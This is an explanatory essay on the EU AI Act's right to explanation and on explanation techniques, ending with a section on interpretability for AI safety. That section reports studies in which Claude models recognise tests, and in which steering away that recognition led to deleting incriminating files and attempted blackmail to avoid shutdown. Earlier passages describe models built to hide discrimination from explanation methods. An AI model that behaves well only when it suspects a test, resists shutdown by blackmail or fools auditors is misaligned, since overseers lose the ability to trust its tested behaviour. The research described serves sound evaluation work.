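The person must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, but she does not have to prove it. Requiring proof would defeat the purpose, because a woman who suspects that a bank discriminated against her may need the explanation to find out whether it did.

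If these conditions are met, the deployer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements". A bank might tell a loan applicant that he scored 412 and that it normally refuses anyone below 450. It might add that two missed repayments and a recent change of job did most to lower the score, and that a loan officer reviewed his payslips and found no reason to make an exception. The Parliament's 2023 version required an explanation of the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data. "Main elements" is vaguer and may allow a deployer to leave out how much each factor counted.

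Article 86(2) allows Union or national law to make exceptions to the right to an explanation, for instance to protect a police investigation. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other Union law does not already provide it.

### What Article 86 adds to the GDPR

Because of Article 86(3), a person looks to the GDPR first. The two rights compare as follows.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
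|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | AI systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Human role | The decision is fully automated, or someone else draws strongly on an automated score | A human may take the decision |
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer that took the decision |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
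| When | On request, including before a decision | After a decision that the person considers harmful |

Most of what is new is in the row on the human role. Suppose the loan officer really weighs the score of 412 against payslips and an interview before refusing the loan. Under the SCHUFA test, the score might not count as an automated decision. The GDPR would still let the applicant obtain his personal data, but probably not the logic behind the score. Article 86 would require the bank to tell him what part the score played and the main elements of the whole decision, including the officer's own reasons, which the GDPR right to an explanation of automated processing does not cover.

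Commentators disagree about how much this right will matter in practice. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, welcomes it but predicts that its effect will be limited, because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86 and has greater ambitions for it. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively.

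BEUC is concerned with the quality of explanations, and AlgoSoc with how many people will get one. AlgoSoc's doubts look justified, and other EU laws continue to reduce the number of cases left to Article 86. The SCHUFA ruling brought many credit scores under the GDPR even though a bank formally makes the decision. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers demand an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. A 2024 directive gives people who work through digital platforms a comparable right. Article 86 will matter more where no such law exists, for example when an employer, a university or a life insurer uses a high-risk system and a human makes the final decision.

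Article 86 may also have a gap. It gives a claim against a deployer that both uses the system and takes the decision, but in a case like SCHUFA, the agency would run the scoring system and the bank would receive only the score and take the decision. A court could treat the score as the agency's decision, as the CJEU did under the GDPR, or regard a bank that buys scores as a deployer. The text does not clearly support either solution.

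The penalties are weaker as well. The Act's list of breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover covers a deployer's duties under Article 26 but not those under Article 86. Any fine for refusing an explanation therefore depends mostly on national law. The exception is systems that the AI Office supervises directly, because the Omnibus made every infringement involving them punishable by fines up to the same limits.

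### The first references to the Court of Justice

Two Bulgarian lawsuits have already brought Article 86 before the CJEU. In the first, the telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of charges was an automated decision under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In November 2024 the Sofia District Court sent the CJEU 17 questions.

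*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) lists a Sofia court's questions. The court asks whether a consumer may learn which algorithm produced his invoices and what went into it. It asks whether Article 86 of the AI Act lets a court demand the source code and "the black box data" from the company. It also asks whether a consumer can be made to pay legal costs if the company explained its algorithm only after suing him.

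The questions are central to how useful an explanation is in court, but the case is poorly suited to settling them. Calculating a phone bill is not one of the uses in Annex III, so the first condition of Article 86 does not seem to be met. Article 74 specifically gives supervisory authorities access to source code, under strict conditions, and it would be surprising if the general words of Article 86 gave an ordinary litigant more. A court that needs to see a secret calculation would do better to rely on the GDPR, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires companies to show allegedly secret material to the judge.

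The Sofia court referred a second set of questions in the same dispute in July 2025. The CJEU rejected them as manifestly inadmissible in December 2025 because the Bulgarian judge had not given enough information about why an answer was needed or how the EU rules related to Bulgarian law (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). That order did not decide the first reference.

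The other lawsuit is between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. An expert used software to prepare a report for the court. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes the software as simulating a road accident from data the expert enters. The same Sofia court asks whether this is a high-risk system, since Annex III includes certain AI that assists judges. It also asks whether the expert must explain the algorithm in full, including elementary calculations, or whether it is enough that he checked the result against his professional knowledge.

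EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on the reference, points out that courts can hardly use commercial software if the expert must disclose the whole algorithm, because no vendor will hand it over. If he need not disclose it, he can explain only as much as the software licence allows. The commentary doubts that the software is high-risk on a literal reading, because a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority. But it suggests that the CJEU could apply the SCHUFA test and ask whether the judge draws strongly on a result that neither she nor the expert produced.

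Neither reference is likely to produce a definition of "clear and meaningful". In May 2026, Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that both had structural problems and that neither could succeed on Article 86, at least not yet. One problem is that both disputes began before the article applied. In the DZI case, the Sofia court expressly asks whether it may seek an interpretation of rules that do not yet apply.

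### What the authorities can see

The technical documentation is the fullest account of a high-risk system, but it does not go to the people subject to the system's decisions. Under Article 11, the provider must draw it up before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, it must include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and how relevant its parameters are. The provider must also assess which technical measures will help deployers interpret the outputs. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, use a simplified form.

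National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, have access to this documentation under Article 74. Where relevant and necessary for their work, providers must also give them full access to the data used to train, validate and test the system, remotely if appropriate. Authorities can get access to the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted the tests and checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

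A neural network's source code defines its structure and how it learns, but does not include its weights. An inspector with only the code for the bank's scoring tool could not reproduce the score of 412. Article 74 does not mention weights, so it is unclear whether the article's term "source code" covers them.

By contrast, Annex VII explicitly requires providers to give a notified body access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", if the body makes a reasoned request and cannot verify the system in any other reasonable way. This is the only high-risk rule that clearly gives an outsider access to a model's internals. It applies to AI in regulated products that need outside certification and to some biometric systems. Providers of credit-scoring and recruitment tools assess their own compliance without a notified body, so the rule does not cover them.

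In July 2026, the AI Office gained the power to supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Under the new Article 75a, it can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", inspect their premises and question staff. "Access" could include model weights, although the provision does not mention them. A software company that builds a scoring tool on another firm's model remains under national supervision.

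These powers all serve to check whether a system complies with the Act, and none obliges an authority to study what a model has learned. A refused applicant cannot use them herself, but she can complain to the market surveillance authority or turn to a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Under the amended Article 77, such a body can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. An equality body that compared the scoring tool's test results for men and women might find a pattern that no individual explanation would have shown.

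### What the Omnibus postponed, and whether Article 86 moved

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to its recitals, the reasons were late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive than expected.

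The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. These contain the classification of high-risk systems in Article 6 and every provider and deployer duty described above, from Article 11 to Article 26, including the notice to affected people. Articles 74 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. On paper, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave consumers before the amendment.

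In practice nobody can use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Article 111(2), on systems already in use, would block a claim even if Article 86 applied now through its direct reference to Annex III, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules begin only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. A bank that uses a scoring tool today therefore has no duty under Article 86.

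Many of those tools will stay outside the Act after that date. According to the Omnibus recitals, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. It is less clear how this applies to software that its makers retrain every few months. Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", a defined term for changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect compliance or the system's purpose. That definition is hard to apply to an old system that never had such an assessment.

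Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, even if no one has changed them. Private companies have no final deadline, so a bank that installs a scoring tool in November 2027 and never changes its design might never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86. Its duties under the GDPR, however, apply from the first score.

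## Whether explanation techniques meet the legal standard

A bank that refuses an applicant must tell her how its model used her data, but the law does not specify a technique for determining this. Research focuses on two post-hoc methods. Feature attribution divides a score among the facts used to calculate it. Counterfactual explanation identifies a change in those facts that would have altered the decision.

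An invented lender with a simple formula is enough to show how both work:

score = 500 + 0.04 × monthly income − 30 × missed payments + 5 × years at address

The pass mark is 600. An applicant with €1,800 a month, one missed payment and two years at her address scores 500 + 72 − 30 + 10 = 552, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has €2,500 a month, 0.5 missed payments and six years at the same address, and scores 615.

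### Dividing the score among the facts

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now one of the most widely used attribution methods. It relies on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the three facts about the applicant, and the amount to divide is the −63-point gap between her score and the average.

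The calculation starts with none of her facts known, so the best estimate of her score is the average, 615. It then reveals her facts one at a time, fills in the others with the values of typical applicants, and records how far the expected score moves at each step. Because the order can matter, it repeats this for every possible order and takes the average movement for each fact. In symbols, the attribution of fact *i* is

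φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of facts, *S* stands for each group of facts that does not include *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected score when only the facts in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

In a linear formula like the lender's, each fact moves the score by the same amount whenever it comes up. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the facts vary independently of each other, the attribution is then just the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average:

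- income: 0.04 × (1,800 − 2,500) = −28
- missed payments: −30 × (1 − 0.5) = −15
- years at address: 5 × (2 − 6) = −20

These add up to −63, the whole gap between 615 and 552.

The order matters when facts interact, as they do in the phone company's formula, 10 − 3 × max(0, 2L − Y). The woman the company refused had three late payments and one year at her address, and scored −5. A reference customer with no late payments and three years at their address scores 10. Starting from that score, revealing her late payments first lowers it by 9, and revealing her time at the address then lowers it by another 6. Revealing her time at the address first changes nothing, and her late payments then lower the score by 15. The averages are −12 for late payments and −3 for time at the address.

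If the reference customer has lived at the address for five years instead of three, he still scores 10, but the attributions become −9 and −6. The address now counts for twice as much as before, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed, because an attribution always depends on a comparison group that somebody has chosen.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine three properties: they add up to the score, they give nothing to a missing input, and an input's share never falls when a model changes to depend on it more. The proof does not settle which comparison group to use or how to fill in the unknown facts. If recent movers tend to earn less, the −28 would generally depend on whether the lender filled in a missing income from all applicants or only from recent movers. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that such dependencies between inputs can make attributions disagree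 even for an input that enters the model linearly.

### Finding the smallest change that alters the outcome

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal version changes as little as possible. To find it, a computer keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

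λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where *f* is the model, *y′* is the score the person needs, and *d* measures how far x′ is from her real data *x*. The search increases λ until the altered input comes close enough to the target score. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the change in each fact after dividing it by how much that fact typically varies between people. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two facts.

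The refused applicant needs 48 more points to reach the pass mark. She would get them if her monthly income rose by €1,200 to €3,000. Clearing the missed payment would add only 30 points, leaving her at 582.

| Fact | Applicant | Average | Attribution | Change that would be enough on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,800 | €2,500 | −28 | Raise it to €3,000 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −15 | None |
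| Years at address | 2 | 6 | −20 | Raise them to 11.6 |

She could also clear the missed payment and earn €450 more. Which of these changes is smallest depends on the distance measure. If incomes typically vary by €500 and years at an address by three, earning €1,200 more has a distance of 1,200 / 500 = 2.4 and staying at her address for 9.6 more years has a distance of 9.6 / 3 = 3.2, so the income change is smaller. If incomes typically varied by only €300, the income change would have a distance of 4, and the software would recommend the address change instead.

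Wachter and colleagues' search for counterfactual explanations sometimes produced unrealistic values in their own experiments. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a plain distance measure, the search gave students racial values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data only used 0 and 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search produced earlier grade averages as high as 8.4, while the students' real averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.7. Scaling each variable by its usual spread produced sensible results.

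### Which answer the Court's wording favours

The applicant's attributions explain why she scored below the average applicant. Income contributed most to the gap, followed by her short time at the address and then the missed payment. The counterfactual, which explains why she scored below 600, leaves out the missed payment because clearing it would not have been enough to reach 600.

The attributions are also a poor guide to what she should do. Clearing the missed payment would add 30 points and raising her income to the average would add 28, yet the missed payment ranks last. This is because applicants average half a missed payment, so hers looks less unusual than her income.

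In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) expressly suggested only one kind of explanation that could be enough, which is to tell people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual. The Vienna court had asked whether a company must disclose a list of items, including the influence of each input on the rating, which is roughly what an attribution provides. The CJEU did not adopt that list. It also framed the question as whether people can demand an "exhaustive" explanation, but left that word out of its answer.

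Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because they "do not attempt to convey the logic involved", but the CJEU reads Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR as also requiring the company to explain which of the applicant's data it used. A letter that mentioned only the €3,000 would leave out the missed payment and the address, both of which lowered her score.

The lender could correct that in a few sentences by telling her that it used her income, her missed payment and her two years at the address, and that all three put her below the average applicant. It could add that an income of €3,000 would have been enough, but that clearing the missed payment alone would not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly matches counterfactuals to the affected person and SHAP values for a single case to whoever adjudicates it.

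### When one refusal has several explanations

With three facts, the calculation can be exact. An exact SHAP value for one of *n* facts requires 2^(n−1) groups, which is more than 500 million for a model with 30 facts. A fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees, but for most others the software estimates the values from random samples.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how this sampling affects the result. They trained five types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks, on four public datasets about income, credit and diabetes, each covering 392 to 45,960 people. They then explained the same predictions five times, each time using a different sample of 100 people to fill in the unknown facts. In a case from a German credit dataset, one run ranked the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the loan's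 duration as the three most important reasons for a refusal. Another run, for the same model, applicant and refusal, ranked savings, the state of the current account and credit history highest.

Disagreement of this kind was widespread, even for high-confidence predictions. On larger datasets, the sampling usually caused more of it than retraining the model did, while on smaller ones the reverse was usually true. Replacing the sample with a few representative clusters, a common remedy, gave steadier rankings, but these could differ sharply from the ones calculated with the full data. A lender that checked only whether its explanations were consistent might therefore choose a method that repeatedly gives inaccurate rankings.

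Computing time is a weak excuse for not repeating the calculation. One of the experiments took about 24 hours to explain predictions for 9,000 people, or some ten seconds per person. A lender writing to one refused applicant could therefore run the calculation again and mention only the factors that rank highest every time.

Attribution methods also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reported that 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed met such disagreements in their daily work. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the 2022 study compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs identically.

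According to the 2026 paper, much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. Two analysts who choose different reference customers for the phone company's formula will get different attributions without either making a mistake. On this view, the real warning sign is a method that ranks the factors differently each time it runs with the same settings. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does not help the applicant much, because the lender chooses the method and the comparison group, and the applicant will probably never hear of the alternatives.

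*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the same explanation method to different models. It covers 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the cases in which two models made the same predictions, the rank correlation between their SHAP explanations was below 0.5. Disagreement was much more common between different types of model, such as a tree-based and a linear one, than within one type. In one illustration, the explanation for the tree-based model attributes a defendant's high risk score mainly to earlier convictions, while the explanation for the linear model attributes it mainly to age.

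This result is less damaging to the legal duty than it sounds. Models count as equivalent in the study if they give the same yes or no to everyone in the dataset, even if they calculate quite different scores. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so lenders that apply different procedures ought to give different explanations. The study does undermine any suggestion that an attribution, which describes one model, reveals the real-world reasons why someone is a bad risk.

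### Explanations that hide discrimination

Instability is accidental, but a lender might also want a misleading explanation. To fill in unknown facts, SHAP feeds the model artificial applicants who combine one person's data with other people's, and some of them look unlike any real person. LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around a single case, also uses altered inputs. In 2019, Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated when an input looked like a real person but followed a harmless rule when it looked artificial. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes experiments on predicting income and reoffending in which such models completely hid their discrimination from both methods and lost very little accuracy.

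A lender can get a similar effect without changing the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to train a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. It also used a second dataset of 25,524 people on public health insurance. The researchers changed only how the explanation described age and race. For one person, grouping ages into 12 bands moved age from the most important factor to the fifth. Merging White people with Black or Asian people could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

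In the credit example, suppose the lender describes the applicant's time at her address as "under ten years" and represents that band by its middle value, five. If the average stays at six, the attribution for the address shrinks from −20 to 5 × (5 − 6) = −5. Her time there now looks almost typical, and the explanation still correctly predicts a refusal. Analysts often group ages and durations for innocent reasons, so it would be hard to prove that one did so to hide something.

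Defences against manipulated explanations are improving. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and tested a measure of explanation quality called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. However, the models in that test based their decisions on the protected characteristic alone, and a lender would probably use a much less crude model.

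Counterfactuals are harder to fake, since anyone with access to the model can check one by running it, but a lender can choose which to disclose. In the law school experiment, the network was biased against black students, and for both black students in the published examples, the closest counterfactual included changing their race to white. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to reach a different result.

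### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

The GDPR explanation exists to help people contest a decision, so it should be judged by whether it does. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from *recourse*, which means learning how to get a better result next time. Recourse takes the decision for granted and concerns things the person can change, such as income. Contesting a decision requires evidence that it was wrong, and the most useful evidence often concerns things the person cannot change, such as sex or ethnic origin, so the same counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

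They illustrate this with a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. If the extra year is the smaller change, the usual software returns only that explanation. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should also be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whose work they discuss, call the practice of picking the convenient explanation "explanation hacking".

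Disclosing everything would also be complicated. Suppose a model rejects a black woman and would have rejected her as a white woman or a black man, but would have accepted her as a white man. Checking her race and sex separately would miss this, so ruling out discrimination also requires checking combinations. With ten yes-or-no characteristics there are 1,023 combinations. Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactuals are an efficient way to find mistakes in the data. If the lender had recorded a missed payment that never happened, a letter about an income of €3,000 would not alert the applicant to it, so she would need the list of her data.

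*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly concludes that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for contesting decisions. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own variations on the model. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues for a legal right to do this, without disclosure of the model's internals. The applicant could then test the change she suspects matters, instead of relying on the lender's choice. Lenders could object that this would expose trade secrets. If the invented lender returned exact scores, the applicant could work out its entire formula from her own score and three well-chosen queries. Returning only "accepted" or "refused" and limiting the number of attempts would reveal much less.

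These arguments concern what explanations can do in principle, and none was tested on refused applicants. The 2022 interviews were with data scientists. Lundberg and Lee ran user studies to find out whether SHAP matched human intuition, not whether it helps anyone win a dispute. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a short guide to each explanation because non-experts easily misread the output. It is reasonable to expect that a clear counterfactual helps people more than a ranking of factors does, but none of these works measured how many more wrong decisions it would help applicants overturn or loan officers catch.

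The techniques seem even less adequate for loan officers. Under the AI Act's oversight rules, an officer should be able to tell when the system goes wrong. A ranking that changes on every run does little to help her do that, and one that someone has tidied up might make a bad score look reasonable.

### The case for models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since before these results that lenders, courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises her argument that an interpretable model usually loses little accuracy in high-stakes settings, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims otherwise. The standard example is the work of Caruana and colleagues on pneumonia. Their interpretable model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because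 hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Doctors could spot and remove this dangerous pattern because they could read the model.

Unlike Rudin, Lundberg and Lee assumed that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets, which creates a tension between accuracy and interpretability. But they agreed with Rudin that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Wachter and colleagues worried that requiring companies to explain a model's internal logic to laypeople could prohibit many standard techniques, since even their small law school network had 941 weights.

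Readable models can also mislead. Wachter and colleagues cite work by Grgić-Hlača and others in which models that relied mainly on inputs people considered fair were slightly more racist, and less accurate. Huang and Grote discuss other critics, who think that a model's track record is what justifies trusting it and that demanding transparency from software holds it to a higher standard than human officials.

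None of these replies is very strong for a lender that scores people on a few dozen facts in a table. The lender can test whether a readable model predicts defaults about as well as an opaque one. If the readable model does, the lender gains exact attributions and avoids the sampling problem. Rudin's burden of proof seems right in that case. It is much harder to apply to a tool that uses a language model to read application letters or interviews, since nobody has a short formula that can do the same task. Even a lender with a readable formula must explain its result to the applicant in plain words.

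### What a lender can explain without opening the model

A lender can meet the duty to explain a single decision without studying the model's internals. It knows which data it used, and it can rerun the model with a different income or one fewer missed payment and report the result. Each of these counterfactuals can be checked against the model that made the decision, so they are faithful in a narrow but useful way, even for a neural network whose weights no one can interpret. Attributions can supplement them if the lender uses a sensible comparison group and leaves out factors that change from run to run.

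The lender must do this with the model it actually used. An explanation from a simpler model that usually agrees with the real one could repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of describing a calculation other than the one that led to the refusal. If the tool is a language model, the lender can't simply forward its chain of thought, which may not reflect what produced the answer.

An outsider may not be able to tell whether an explanation is honest. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a 2022 proof that a company can present a fair-looking stand-in for an unfair model, even if all the model's predictions are public, when the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model directly. An authority that suspects this should ask for the deployed model and run it on real applicants' records. Wachter and colleagues thought that large-scale statistics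 were better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. These tests require access to the model, and perhaps its code, but not knowledge of what its weights represent.

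## Inspecting model internals for safety

A lender can explain a refusal by rerunning its model with different data, because the explanation concerns one applicant. A developer deciding whether a very capable model is safe to release has to predict its behaviour on untested inputs. Developers usually test the model on many inputs and assume it will behave the same way after release. Safety interpretability matters mainly because that assumption may be wrong.

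### The argument for looking inside

The argument for inspecting a model's internals is that a capable model may behave well because it detects a test, in which case good behaviour in tests cannot show that it is safe. Its activations may show what its behaviour does not. Each step of this argument is open to objection.

Developers have good evidence that models detect tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its 2025 report on pre-release tests of that model, describes 100 invented scenarios (honeypots) that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing unethical in any of them, but more than 80 per cent of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic declined to report full results from similar tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for the same reason. In a passage quoted by the software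 developer Willison, the company wrote that it did not trust those tests to represent the model's behaviour in similar real situations.

A model's detecting a test does not prove that the detection caused its good behaviour, though. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, one participant argues that the model could not have known that some of the evaluation situations were tests, because it could easily meet them in real use. Another replies that this is weak evidence, because a scheming model would do best to misbehave only very rarely, when it was very confident.

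The claim that behaviour cannot settle the matter also has critics. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The second point holds only if tests resemble real use closely enough for the model to treat them alike. Developers could make tests more realistic, as Anthropic also recommends, but they may struggle to keep up with models' ability to recognise tests. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use.

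Inspecting a model's activations may reveal dangerous tendencies that don't show in its behaviour, but only if the tools are good enough. A tool that reads only part of a model can miss such a tendency, and one that produces plausible but wrong labels can mislead its users. These problems are more serious for some methods than for others.

### What each method can show

Suppose a model's activation at some point has only two numbers, though a real model's would have thousands. The activation is (5, 2) while the model answers a question about viruses. The developer wants to know whether the model is getting the answer wrong on purpose.

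A *linear probe* is a simple formula for detecting one chosen concept in a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from labelled cases, such as 500 answers that they told the model to get wrong and 500 honest mistakes, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. If that direction is (0.6, 0.8), an answer with activations (5, 2) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. With a threshold of 3, the probe would flag that answer as deliberately wrong.

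Probes take little compute, but each one detects only the concept its makers chose. A high reading is evidence that the activation contains information correlated with the label, but it does not show that the model uses that information. The labelled examples may also differ from the cases that matter, since a model instructed to answer badly might process the question differently from one that does so unprompted.

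A *sparse autoencoder* does not need a chosen concept. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the technique as finding sparse, linear reconstructions of a model's activations. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation *a* as a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

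Here each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. In the standard version, training minimises

‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder penalises poor reconstruction of the model's activations and the use of many features at once. A person or another AI model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and labels it, for example as "fictional content". When the feature is strong on another text, this suggests that the model represents something that text has in common with the others, but the label is only a guess at what they share. Sparse autoencoders are therefore best suited to suggesting what to investigate.

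An *attribution graph* traces how features combine to produce one output. The phone company's formula, in which h = max(0, 2L − Y) and the score is 10 − 3h, gives a simple example. The refused applicant's three late payments add 6 to h, her one year at the address subtracts 1, and the resulting h of 5 takes 15 points off her score. These numbers, drawn as arrows, form a complete graph of her refusal. In a language model, the arrows connect features, and their strengths are calculated by treating the network as if it were linear near one particular input. The graph can therefore support a claim about which features led to that output, but not about the model in general. In the phone company's model, the graph for a customer with no late payments would look different, because h would be zero and her time at the address would have no effect.

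*Steering* means changing an activation to see how the output changes. To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, researchers can subtract 4.6 times that direction from (5, 2), which leaves (2.24, −1.68) and a probe reading of zero, and then let the model continue. If the model now answers correctly, the direction influenced its answer. Steering is the most direct way to support a causal claim, but a large enough change in any direction disrupts the model's output, so researchers need to compare the result with equally large changes in random directions.

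### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Steering can help check whether recognising a test affects how well a model behaves. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic chose 14 directions that might represent recognition of a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of sentences. For example, researchers subtracted the activation for a sentence about an AI having a conversation from the activation for one about an AI undergoing testing. They then suppressed each direction in turn and ran the 100 honeypots again.

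Suppressing any of the directions reduced how often the model wrote that it was in a test. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, at rates mostly between 0 and 5 per cent but as high as 8 to 9 per cent. In one case the model deleted incriminating files that it had previously refused to touch. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength reduced the remarks by less and led to no misbehaviour.

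The control makes it unlikely that the misbehaviour came only from damage to the model, but the results do not show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was secretly malicious. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots without any steering. Suppression raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent in a separate set of 50 tests about sabotaging research, and the rate stayed at zero in tests about financial crime. Anthropic also notes that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, which requires no plan to deceive.

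*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026, took this further with a method called the Jacobian lens. The lens translates an activation into a list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. For each layer of the network, the researchers calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

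where *h* is an activation in that layer and *h_final* is the activation in the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. The average covers 1,000 passages of text, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the weights that the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

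The researchers applied the lens while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read invented emails in which an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens produced words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", and also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

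| | Unmodified model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

A developer who saw no blackmail in 180 runs would normally conclude that the true rate was below about 2 per cent. The experiment shows why that conclusion can be wrong, because it assumes that the test runs resemble real use. The modified model's 7 per cent rate is not an estimate of the rate in real use, since nobody will use that model. The modified model still refused in the large majority of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

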